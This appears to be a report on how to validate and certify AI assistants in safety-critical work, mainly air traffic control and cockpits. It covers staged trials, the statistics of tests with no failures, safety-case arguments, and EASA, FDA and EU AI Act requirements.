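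Deliberately adding AI errors would improve these trials more than any other change. Bonelli's account of CODA describes no scenario in which the AI mishandled a flight, and the runway trial didn't test error detection. Controllers will look harder for errors after meeting one wrong order, so each controller's first gives the most realistic result. If eight controllers each met one wrong order and all caught it, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% would require 59 controllers to all catch their first error, and a single-runway tower probably employs far fewer.

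A trial with eight controllers would still be worth running, because it is much better at revealing a serious problem than at proving none exists. If controllers missed three in ten wrong orders, there would be a 94% chance of seeing at least one miss in the trial.

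## How can results from different stages support one safety argument?

A team can combine the conclusions of its tests in a written argument in which each test supports a different claim. Pooling the raw results is harder to justify, because the team has usually changed the design, the participants and the testbed by the last stage.

### Why the raw data do not add up

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's task group dropped its plan to aggregate raw data across stages after outside experts objected at a workshop in San Francisco in June 2017. (The foreword to the agency's report gives the year as 2018, but the agenda and conclusions give 2017.) The group chose instead to combine each stage's results, such as its conclusions. It still mentions combining data in two places in the published text, and in one of them it asks the team to justify doing so.

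Suppose a tower is testing a runway assistant. In a part-task simulation with light traffic, controllers notice 38 of 40 wrong orders. In a full simulation with heavy traffic, they notice 6 of 10. The combined rate is 44 of 50, or 88%, which doesn't describe performance in either setting. The combined rate also depends on how many light-traffic trials the team ran. With 100 of them instead of 40, and the same success rate in each setting, it would rise to 92% even though the tool had not improved.

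Traffic may not be the only difference between the two tests. The designers may also have changed the display, the team may have replaced retired controllers with working ones, and the simulator may have gained radio calls. Nobody can tell from a total which of these changes mattered.

The separate conclusions are more useful. Controllers nearly always recognise a wrong order when they have little else to do, but miss many when they are busy. Together, these findings suggest that the display is clear enough but does not attract attention, so the designers can start by making it more noticeable.

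Pooling results within one stage is easier to defend than pooling across stages. Partly for this reason, the agency's example groups tests into periods when the design stays roughly the same. If two part-task sessions a week apart use the same software and similar controllers, a team can reasonably pool their results.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three main elements. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is what the team observed or calculated. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers often leave it out because it seems obvious to them.

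*Demonstrating and argumenting safety of I&C systems* (Valkonen, Tommila et al., 2017) lists faults from a case study of a safety document that a nuclear company had submitted to its regulator. Some claims were weak and only suggested a connection, while others were unstated and readers had to infer them. The document sometimes gave an example instead of showing that a claim was true in general, or did not explain which hazard a design feature removed. It also did not always make clear whether a source described a concept or a validated specification. This last fault is especially dangerous in a staged project, because a reader could mistake a result from a mock-up for one from the finished system.

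A safety argument for an invented runway tool similar to the one at Alicante could claim that *in traffic of up to 40 flights an hour, controllers notice at least 95% of sequences that put a departure too close in front of an arrival, before they clear the departure for take-off.* Because the claim specifies the traffic, the type of error, the deadline and the success rate, a test could disprove it much more easily than "controllers can detect errors".

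The team divides the claim into four parts, all of which must be true. In these results, which are also invented, every controller noticed the error this time.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows enough to reveal the error | In a walkthrough, three experts found the error in all 12 drawings | They used only what was on the screen | They knew that they were looking for errors |
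| A controller who looks at the order recognises that it is wrong | In a part-task simulation, 40 controllers met one wrong order each, and all noticed | Nobody had warned them, and each met only one error | Traffic was light |
| A busy controller notices in time | In a full simulation, 10 other controllers met one wrong order each, and all noticed before clearing the take-off | They did the whole job at 40 flights an hour | Ten trials are very few |
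| Controllers still notice after months of using the tool | None yet | None yet | Experience may make them less watchful |

The team has recorded no failures, but it has not yet supported the claim. The last part of the claim has no evidence, and the third has too little to establish a rate of 95%. Someone who saw only "62 successes out of 62" might miss both problems.

Early evidence also helps explain later failures. If three controllers in the full simulation had missed the wrong order, the part-task result would suggest that they had not looked at it, rather than looked and failed to understand it. Evaluators can use the early trials this way without adding them to the later ones.

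### The systems usability case and the portfolio

Finnish researchers have developed a version of the safety case for control rooms, called the systems usability case. Before planning any tests, the team divides its overall goal into sub-goals and gives each an acceptance criterion. In an example that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency quotes, operators must be able to bring the reactor to a safe state if they cannot use the main control room. The criterion is a core outlet temperature below 140°C, and the team can test this by simulating a fire that forces the crew out of the room.

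After the tests, the team labels each result that meets its criterion a "human engineering consistency" and each one that misses it a human engineering discrepancy. The team then argues back from these results to claims about the sub-goals, and from those claims to a conclusion about the whole control room. Some sub-goals can concern a single part, such as a new alarm system, so the method can use tests run before the parts are integrated.

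A team should not simply count favorable and unfavorable results, because thirty displays that work well do not make up for one that hides a fire. The method lets the team add or remove sub-goals as the design develops, which is necessary but easy to abuse. If the team removes a sub-goal soon after a failed test, it should record why.

*Application of Systems Usability Case in an Integrated System Validation* (Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to the final test of a control room. Its central question is how to reason from evidence to conclusions. This emphasis is right because two teams can agree on every discrepancy and still disagree about whether the control room is acceptable.

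The agency also proposes that teams keep a portfolio of documents explaining what they validated, how they tested it and why they think the tests were sufficient. The portfolio can include test results, operating experience and risk analyses. The team must identify any part of the system that it did not test and explain what it relied on instead. It must also describe the uncertainty in each conclusion and what this means for later work. For the runway tool, the team would state that no controller had yet used it over a period of months, and would name the later trial meant to fill this gap.

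A large portfolio of evidence can still make a poor safety argument. Boring and Lau warn against submitting fragments of early testing that obscure the safety case. One way to avoid this is to begin the portfolio with the claims and state in each document which claim it supports or weakens. The team can then leave out any document that does neither.

### What a test without failures can prove

If controllers miss wrong orders at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high miss rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

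*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The results from the ten controllers in the full simulation are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%, but the claim allows only 5%.

Even 59 trials may not be enough, because the result holds only if no controller misses the error. If the true miss rate is 2%, well within the limit, the chance of 59 successes in a row is only 30%. A team that decides in advance to allow one miss needs 93 trials.

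The formula also requires independent trials, but repeated runs by one crew are not independent. The crew brings the same training and habits to every run and becomes more alert after the first planted error.

In a paper for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 workshop, Yun Goo Kim describes the final validation for Shin Hanul 1 and 2, two South Korean reactors. Three crews each ran seven scenarios, for a total of 21 runs. Suppose that one crew in five has a habit that makes it fail every time, and that other crews never fail. The chance that three randomly chosen crews include no such crew is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, however many scenarios they run. Treating the 21 runs as independent, each with a 20% chance of failure, would put the chance of seeing no failures at less than 1%.

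Real crews are less consistent than this. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent runs is to divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per crew and *ρ* measures how similar one crew's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With seven runs per crew and a *ρ* of 0.5, 21 runs provide about as much information as five independent ones. Adding crews therefore usually helps more than adding runs with the same crews.

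More complex statistics do not remove this problem. At the same workshop, Yvonne Johansson of the Swedish nuclear regulator described the agency's interest in structural equation modelling, which combines many measures in one model of how they affect each other. An earlier study had used it on 1,232 records from simulated air combat, far more than any control-room test produces, but those records came from only 37 pilots.

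Dina Notte, an ergonomist, doubted whether statistics were suitable for so few crews and scenarios. She noted that French ergonomists rely mostly on expert judgement and debriefings, which can reveal why a crew succeeded. Her doubt is fair, but the bounds are still a useful check on what a team may conclude from trials without failures, because a good debriefing can explain why all ten controllers succeeded without showing that an eleventh would.

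### Dividing a claim that is too large to test

No tower can test 2,995 controllers, so if a safety argument needs a very low failure rate, the team can divide the claim into parts and measure them at different stages.

Suppose that a dangerous order may go unnoticed on no more than 1 in 10,000 departures. In shadow mode, 1,497 departures without a dangerous order would support a rate of at most 1 in 500. In a full simulation, 59 controllers who all caught their first wrong order would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 20. Multiplying the two gives the required figure:

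1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

Testing the whole claim directly would take almost 30,000 departures with controllers using the tool and no dangerous order going unnoticed. The indirect method requires much less testing but more assumptions. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the team can be only 90% confident that both are right. A busy airport may handle 1,497 departures in a couple of weeks, but those weeks may include only one kind of weather.

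The calculation also assumes that controllers catch the tool's real errors as often as the planted ones. If the tool errs mainly in heavy traffic, its mistakes will come when controllers are most likely to miss them. The team can reduce this problem by modelling the planted errors on mistakes the tool made in shadow mode, including harmless ones.

### Giving early trials less weight

A team may still want to give early trials some weight if those trials tested almost the same thing as later ones. One method, called a power prior, counts each early trial as a fraction of a late trial.

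The calculation below starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. If *w* is the weight of an early trial, the mean estimate of the failure rate is

(1 + *w* × early failures + late failures) / (2 + *w* × early trials + late trials).

For the runway tool, there were no failures in 40 early trials or 10 late ones.

| Weight of each early trial | Equivalent number of late trials | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound |
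|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.3% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 50 | 1.9% | 5.7% |

(The bounds are slightly lower than the earlier formula gives, because the uniform prior has the effect of one extra success.)

The controllers did the same thing in all three rows. The estimate falls from 8.3% to 1.9% only because someone chose a different weight, so the weight needs its own evidence.

The team could plant similar errors in both testbeds and compare how often controllers miss them. It could also check whether part-task results predicted full-simulation results in earlier projects, though it would have to consider design changes too. Boring and Lau want research of this kind, but they think too little is known about measurement errors in the nuclear industry to guide such corrections. They suggest recording crews' performance during routine simulator training, which American operators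 already attend for about five weeks a year. Those records would show how much results normally vary between crews, scenarios and the experts who rate them.

Until better evidence exists, a reviewer can ask how much weight the early trials would need to bring the mean below 3%. Each would have to count for more than 0.53 of a late trial. An experienced controller may be able to judge whether a quiet half-hour at a desktop simulator is worth half a session in a busy tower, even if nobody can justify an exact number.

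The team should choose how much weight to give the early trials before seeing the results. If 10 of the 40 early controllers had missed the error, the mean estimated miss rate would be 21% with the early trials at full weight and 8.3% with them at zero weight. A team choosing the weight afterwards would be tempted to dismiss the early trials as unrealistic to get the lower figure.

Giving a biased test a low weight does not remove its bias, either. If errors are easier to notice in light traffic, the early trials measure a different failure rate, and giving them any weight above zero makes the estimate too optimistic. For the runway tool, the best weight for the 40 early trials is probably zero. They still support the part of the claim about recognising a wrong order, where light traffic matters less.

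### A series of design tests against one final test

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, argue in *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* (2017) that a series of formative tests, run early to improve a design, gives more complete evidence of safety than a single summative test of the finished design.

Boring and Lau start from the regulator's need to predict whether a control room will support reasonably safe operation for the whole licence period, perhaps 20 years. They would admit any evidence that improves this prediction, weighted by quality. They think a final test with few crews and scenarios is too limited to be the only evidence, and that treating it that way wastes what the project learned earlier.

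A series of evaluations also shows how the design developed. Under the modernisation plan for a group of American plants, operators and human-factors specialists assess each new system when it is 30%, 70% and 100% complete. If operators misread a display in the first round and read the corrected version properly in the second, the record shows why the display looks as it does.

Early sessions can reveal uses of the system that a final test may miss, because they often take place before anyone has written the procedures. Operators explore the system and use it in ways its designers did not plan, which Boring and Lau regard as evidence of how it copes with unforeseen use. These sessions are a good way to find surprises, but an operator exploring a prototype at leisure is under much less pressure than one dealing with an unforeseen accident.

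Much of this evidence concerns designs that no longer exist. The usual reply is that the team can retest what has changed, and that the reasons for earlier decisions remain relevant. This works well for a display unchanged since the second round, but less well for an AI model retrained since then.

A falling number of errors also doesn't show that the final number is low enough. If operators make 12 errors in the first round, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, the trend is encouraging, but one of the last three could still cause an accident. Participants may also have improved through practice, as some probably did in the APR1400 tests. Boring and Lau therefore keep the final test and describe it as the culmination of the earlier work.

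Early tests also tend to have looser standards, so a pass may mean only that nobody complained. These tests may use few operators and simple scenarios, and measure which design people prefer, although people do not always perform best with the design they like. Boring notes that there is no standard process for deciding what counts as satisfactory performance with a new system, especially early in design.

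Companies may hesitate to disclose early failures in a licence application. Boring and Lau want regulators to treat a fault that designers found and corrected as a sign of a good process. That would help, but a company could still submit only its most favourable results. Giving the regulator a list of planned tests at the start of the project would be safer, because the regulator could then notice if a result was missing.

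The laboratory's argument is convincing if "more complete" refers to the range of questions. A series of tests can show whether people understand a display, why they make mistakes and whether a correction worked. It does not give a better estimate of how often trained users will fail with the finished system, and Boring and Lau expect the final test to have more representative users and a wider range of scenarios. Ten rounds of design testing for the runway tool that included no wrong orders would provide almost no support for the worked claim, while one final session with ten wrong orders would provide some. Neither would show whether controllers still notice the errors after six months.

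## How do the stages fit into certification?

A certifier approves a finished design for a stated use, so formal approval comes near the end of a staged programme. The earlier stages supply much of the evidence and give the developer time to find out which evidence the certifier will accept while the design can still change.

### What a certifier approves, and when

EU aviation law defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, organisation or person meets the applicable requirements. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe the usual sequence for an aircraft in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*. In this process, which can take years, the manufacturer applies standards for safety assessment and software, runs ground tests that include simulator sessions, and then has test pilots fly the aircraft in varied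 conditions.

The regulator takes part long before the last test flight. It and the manufacturer negotiate a "certification basis", the set of rules that the design must meet, and the regulator approves the aircraft's systems against those rules. The resulting type certificate covers the aircraft with its equipment installed. A cockpit assistant is therefore approved as part of a particular cockpit, and its record there is not enough to approve it for another aircraft with different alerts.

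Introducing equipment into a control tower requires two decisions. The first is whether the equipment meets its design requirements. The second is whether the tower can safely change how it works to use the equipment, given its procedures, training and staffing. Tests at one airport can support the first decision for many towers, but the second needs evidence specific to each tower.

In the scheme that Stroeve and colleagues use, formal approval falls mainly at level 8 of the technology and human readiness scales (TRL and HRL). The regulator should join at lower levels, while its views can still influence the design. At level 9, it oversees the system in service.

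HRL 8 requires representative users to have tested the finished system in real operations, but the system normally needs approval before anyone may use it that way. Regulators resolve this by first granting limited permissions, such as a permit to fly a test aircraft or to run a restricted trial in a tower. A staged programme therefore leads to several official decisions, each of which needs enough evidence to justify the risk it allows.

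### HUCAN's comparison of research and approval

Stroeve and colleagues developed their scheme in HUCAN, a European project that started in September 2023. According to CORDIS's *Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation*, the project's two planned products are a method for approving highly automated air traffic systems and a toolkit for their designers.

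The project addressed a mismatch between SESAR's handbook and EASA's guidance. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has a handbook for developing and validating new concepts, while EASA's guidance covers what an applicant must show about an AI system. A project can follow the handbook for years and then discover that it lacks evidence EASA expects.

SESAR projects already assess human performance in four steps. The project team describes the concept, identifies its likely effects on people, tests and improves it, and decides whether the results justify moving to the next level of maturity. The team considers roles and procedures, equipment, teamwork, and the transition to the new way of working, including training and staffing.

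Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, compared the handbook with EASA's 2024 guidance, area by area.

| Area | EASA's guidance | SESAR's handbook | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational concept | Covers how users interact with the AI, its explanations and its level of automation | Covers how the system fits into air traffic management as a whole | Describe precisely, in SESAR's existing documents, the conditions in which the AI may operate |
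| Safety | Strict and specific to AI | Offers practical tools and considers success as well as failure | Develop one set of safety indicators for both |
| Security | Concentrates on AI information security | Has a risk method that follows the TRL scale | Add AI threats to SESAR's method, then propose it to EASA as a way to show compliance |
| Ethics | Assesses the product | Governs the conduct of research | Write guidance specific to aviation |
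| Human factors | Sets objectives but lacks standard assessment methods | Has mature methods matched to TRL | Add measures of trust and of teamwork with AI |
| Learning assurance (evidence that developers trained the model properly) | A central process | No direct counterpart | Left to later work |

The human-factors row is the most useful for staged validation because it combines EASA's description of what an applicant should show with SESAR's ways to test it, and neither source has both. A project that measures trust should also count accepted errors, because a controller can report moderate trust in a questionnaire and still accept every wrong suggestion.

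HUCAN's method would require projects to choose the relevant certification objectives at each readiness level and keep a list of those they set aside. Developers could then reuse evidence from research in a later certification application. The project also assembled 15 assessment methods and matched them to readiness levels, placing usability testing at HRL 3 to 6, for example. None of the 15 covers learning assurance, for which Lanzi and colleagues refer readers to methods developed elsewhere.

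Following the method does not guarantee approval. The comparison covered EASA's objectives but not its certification specifications, and only EASA can decide which ways of showing compliance it will officially accept. A group of experts that included EASA staff found the approach sound and useful, but developers in the group found the process hard to apply and wanted the methods to match industry's own validation work more closely. The experts' opinions can help improve the method, but whether it prevents late redesigns will be known only after some projects have used it through to approval.

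### The cockpit rule on pilots and their equipment

Large aeroplanes in Europe must meet CS 25.1302, a rule with a close American equivalent. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues summarise the American version in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. Controls and displays must be clear and accessible, and pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions. The equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene as the task requires. As far as practicable, it must also help suitably skilled crew members manage their own errors.

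EASA's accompanying guidance lets manufacturers show compliance in several ways, from comparison with already approved equipment to tests in the aircraft. In the guidance, a test uses equipment that matches the final design, while an evaluation can use a mock-up or a simulator that does not fully match it. The regulator examines a feature more closely the more novel, complex or integrated it is.

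This leaves plenty of room for staged evidence. For HAIKU's startle assistant, the manufacturer might use a mock-up to show that pilots can read the highlighting on the instruments, and a simulator to show that they can ignore it when it is wrong. A flight test might then show whether turbulence triggers the assistant. The manufacturer would still have to explain why results from an early mock-up apply to the installed version.

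"Predictable" is a demanding standard for a machine-learning system, but it can reasonably be read to mean that pilots should know what kind of help to expect, when it will stop and what happens if they refuse it. They need not be able to calculate the system's output, which they cannot do for a conventional autopilot either. A team can test whether pilots know what to expect by pausing a simulation and asking them what the assistant will do next.

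Neogi and colleagues point out that all these requirements assume a traditional relationship, in which the aircraft is a tool and the pilots are responsible for operating it safely. That assumption fits an assistant that only offers information, but fits less well at EASA's Level 2B, where the pilot and machine can reallocate tasks between them in flight.

A separate part of certification covers equipment failures, and it requires analysts to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each one. Boeing's assumptions about these responses were wrong for the 737 MAX. After the aircraft's two accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, to address such assumptions. A subcommittee has begun drafting reports on how human-factors specialists and safety engineers should work together. Manufacturers run simulator studies with pilots, but they follow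 their own internal procedures. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate the expected responses or what counts as sufficient justification. Until one exists, a manufacturer has good reason to agree on its simulator scenarios with the regulator before running them.

### EASA's AI rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules for public comment on 10 November 2025, as notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. They would apply to HAIKU's runway assistant, at Level 2A, but not to its assistant for city drone traffic, at Level 3A.

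The proposal is the first of two steps. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The comment period for the first closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

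An applicant in late 2026 therefore has to work with draft AI rules, EASA's non-binding concept papers and the ordinary aviation rules. Where those rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, EASA can set special conditions for that design. This makes early discussion with EASA more valuable than it would be under settled rules, which the applicant could simply look up.

EASA extended its draft guidance in June to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules or logic. Developers of these systems can use the guidance to plan, but a system that follows it may still fail to meet the final rule.

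EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA applies this to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may not need to be qualified.

Developers of operational assistants cannot necessarily use this argument just because a controller checks every suggestion. A controller who glances for a few seconds at a new runway order, on the screen the assistant has just rearranged, is not verifying it independently. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question that calls for a full simulation.

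The same caution applies to FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA ran in September. It helps airline crews organise information and compare options. Its maker stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker, but a tired crew with little time may still choose whatever option the system puts first. A certifier would therefore need to see how crews behave when that option is bad.

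### The study of flying with fewer pilots

Some in the industry want to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. A later step would be to have only one pilot on board. A study commissioned by EASA and led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, examined the technical feasibility, operations, human factors and overall safety effect of these ideas.

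The study ended in 2025 without supporting the change. It concluded that, with current cockpits, it is not possible to show sufficiently that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The pilot on duty could fall asleep or become incapacitated, and nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions. The other pilot might also be too groggy to help for some time after waking.

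Simulators can answer some of these questions. A team can let a pilot sleep, wake the pilot with a simulated engine failure and measure how long the pilot takes to understand the situation. It can also have the pilot at the controls stop responding, to test whether the aircraft's monitoring system detects this. Such trials show what happens after a pilot falls asleep or becomes ill, but a claim of equal safety also requires evidence of how often these events would happen over years of night flights, which the trials cannot provide.

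It also needs to account for what the second pilot does in situations that no procedure covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A simulator programme of only standard failures would leave much of this work untested.

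Pilots' associations welcomed the result. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, they call it a clear sign that the concept is not ready and say that commercial interests are driving the push for it. The associations also have a stake, since their members' jobs are at risk. Some of the reaction goes further than the study, which did not show that every possible cockpit would be unsafe with one pilot at the controls. Better monitoring and automation could change the conclusion. But the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the change, so missing evidence is reason enough to withhold support.

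### Simulation, track and road tests for vehicles

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules has developed a method for assessing automated driving that combines several kinds of evidence:

- Simulation covers large numbers of traffic situations, including dangerous ones.
- Track tests check the real vehicle in a selection of those situations.
- Road tests expose it to ordinary traffic.
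- An audit examines the manufacturer's safety case and the way it manages safety.
- Monitoring in service looks for problems that the other methods missed.

A shared catalogue of scenarios connects the stages. For example, a manufacturer could simulate 10,000 cases of another car cutting in, with different speeds and gaps, and repeat 20 of them on a track. Engineers would then look at how the vehicle handles the cut-ins it encounters on public roads. If it brakes late, they can add the case to the simulation to find out how far the problem extends.

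The approach depends on whether the simulator can be trusted, which the UN guidelines call its credibility. An assessor looks at who built and maintains the models, which assumptions they contain and whether the software calculates correctly. The manufacturer must also compare simulated results with physical tests and state the remaining uncertainty. It must do both for its specific use of the simulator, because a model that predicts braking well on dry roads may be wrong on wet ones.

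Suppose the simulated car stops 3.0 metres from an obstacle and the real car stops 2.2 metres away in the same test. If the error in such comparisons can reach a metre, a simulated stop with 0.6 metres to spare doesn't convincingly show that the real car would stop in time. The manufacturer can improve the model, run that case on the track or require a larger margin.

This is a stricter standard than most human-factors simulators have had to meet, and aviation validation teams could borrow much of it. But drivers and controllers vary far more than brakes do, so a team would have to compare simulated and real performance for each kind of behaviour.

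UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, reduces the dependence on human behaviour by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. Except in severe cases, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. In the 2017 motorway comparison, where drivers were told to take their time, the slowest needed 15.41 seconds. A safety argument that required every driver to respond within ten seconds would therefore be weak, but a car that can stop unaided does not need that assumption. An air traffic assistant usually has no such fallback, because an aircraft on approach cannot stop and wait for the controller.

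The new global regulation on automated driving would cover a much wider range of systems. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main forum for a vote planned for June. The regulation has two legal forms because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. UN Regulations generally enter into force about seven months after adoption, so even if the June vote passes, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale could not take effect before early 2027.

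### Tests with users of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the clearest instructions on testing with users. Under its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, manufacturers first analyze how people might misuse a device and which tasks are critical, meaning that a mistake could cause serious harm. During development, they run formative tests, which can be informal and use prototypes.

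The last step is usually a simulated-use test of the final design. Participants must represent the people who will use the device, and the FDA recommends at least 15 from each user group, such as nurses and patients. The room, lighting, noise and interruptions should be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. Participants receive the same training as real users, followed by a gap in which they can forget some of it. Staff watch them perform all the critical tasks without help and interview them afterwards about any mistakes and near misses.

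If a design flaw would cause one user in ten to make a mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. But even if none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. So the FDA does not set a pass rate. The manufacturer has to explain the cause of each serious mistake and show that further design changes are impracticable or would not reduce the remaining risk.

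That approach suits small aviation trials too. If one of eight controllers misses a wrong runway order because a warning covers part of the screen, the trial has revealed a flaw that designers can fix, regardless of how the other seven did. Tests of AI must also include wrong outputs, because a doctor who correctly reads a correct result has completed the critical task without showing what would happen if the result were wrong.

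Simulated use also cannot show the effect on patients. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for AI that supports clinical decisions, covers the stage between laboratory tests and large trials, when a few clinicians first use a system with real patients. Researchers who follow it report how users' agreement with the AI and their skill in using it change over time, along with errors and harm. Following the guideline does not earn a system approval, but it encourages researchers to collect the kind of evidence that was missing before Google's eye-screening system reached Thai clinics.

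To allow for frequent software updates, the FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan with its application describing the changes it expects to make to an AI model, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This would help with an assistant that engineers retrain every few months. The plan should specify when a change in the model's errors calls for another test with users.

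### What the EU AI Act allows

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which could seriously affect safety or rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's deadlines and created more opportunities for testing.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New provisions on sandboxes and real-world testing |
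| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, including some in critical infrastructure and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

The August 2026 date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

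Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to medical devices but reach civil aviation and motor vehicles mainly through those sectors' own laws. Aviation rulemakers must take the requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components, which is why EASA is drafting its own specifications. The 2026 changes extended this duty to more parts of aviation law.

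Most early tests fall outside the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, but real-world testing is not exempt. A team can therefore run walkthroughs, mock-ups and simulator trials without needing permission under the Act, though other laws still apply. Shadow mode is harder to classify, because the system runs on live data but does not influence anyone's work. A team planning to use it should ask the authority first.

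A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where a developer can train, test and validate an AI system for a limited time before release. The developer and the authority agree on a plan with safeguards, and the plan can include tests in real conditions.

Developers can also test in real conditions outside a sandbox. Article 60 sets the conditions for medical devices and other products that the Act covers directly. Aviation and road vehicles come under the new Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that wants to allow them must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The developer must agree a testing plan with the responsible authority and follow the sector's own rules. A control tower in one country might therefore be able to run a trial that the law does not yet provide for in another country.

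Under both articles, a test can last up to six months and can be extended by another six. A year is long enough to see whether controllers gradually stop checking a tool. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw, and qualified people must oversee the test.

Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. Article 60a omits this condition, perhaps because some outputs, such as a car's swerve, can't be reversed. A validation team should still keep the condition where practicable. For example, a controller can usually overrule a proposed runway order, and removing that option from a trial would put aircraft at risk while the team learned little more.

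Another 2026 change could affect how developers describe their products. Under the new text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to assist users or improve efficiency do not count. HAIKU's runway assistant was meant mainly to make better use of the runway, but controllers valued it more as a safety net. Its classification should not depend on which purpose the developer advertises. The Act's original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, and a badly timed take-off order could endanger them. Developers would be unwise to assume that describing such a system as an efficiency tool exempts it from safety tests.

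### Does the Act ban language models from safety-critical work?

The AI Act prohibits particular practices, such as social scoring, and its high-risk requirements depend on what a system is used for, whatever the technology. It contains no general ban on large language models in safety-critical systems, although some aviation papers say it does.

The 2026 amendments, however, suggest that the law does not exclude generative AI, systems built on general-purpose models or "agentic AI". The amendments add a list of AI types for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, and it includes all three. There would be little reason to appoint assessors for excluded technologies. The list does not cover aviation, where EASA and national authorities do the assessing, and a system of a listed type could still fail its assessment.

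The practical obstacle to certifying generative AI is a shortage of accepted methods. Stroeve and colleagues exclude it from their framework, and Lanzi and colleagues warn against stretching requirements written for simpler models to cover it. A language model can give a fluent but false answer, or answer the same question differently when it is reworded. A cockpit assistant that used one would need to be tested for both problems, with pilots who had no other reason to doubt its answers. EASA discussed research on language models at its September conference, so its position may develop. For now, a developer who wants to use a language model will probably have to propose much of the test method as well as the system.

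### Should the regulator take part early?

The main argument for involving regulators early is that it prevents late surprises, such as when the South Korean nuclear project had to separate its safety controls during certification. According to Lanzi and colleagues, developers who take a technology from TRL 2 to TRL 6 before approaching the regulator often have to rework it, or discover that it falls short of existing standards and regulations. EASA already offers contracts for early advice, and it recommends that other authorities hold non-binding technical discussions.

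The runway assistant could face a similar problem, because controllers accept its suggestions by doing nothing. If a regulator decided at TRL 8 that controllers must actively accept each change, the developers would need a new display, and their simulator results on workload and error detection would no longer apply. The regulator could have raised this objection much earlier, after ten minutes with a mock-up.

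A regulator that gives early advice may lose its independence. An official who has suggested a ten-second delay, seen the team build it and attended its trials will find it awkward to conclude later that ten seconds is too short. Nuclear validators usually leave remedies to the designers for much the same reason. The developer may also treat friendly comments as a promise. Early advice can be wrong, too, because the regulator has seen only a sketch. Large companies can probably afford more meetings than small ones, which gives them more influence over how the regulator thinks about a new technology.

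These are good reasons to limit the regulator's early role, but not to postpone it. The regulator can say which questions need answers, which testbed would be convincing and what result would count as a failure, and leave the design to the developer. It should put this advice in writing, and someone who did not give the advice should make the final decision. A small authority with only one AI specialist could ask another country's authority to review the evidence.

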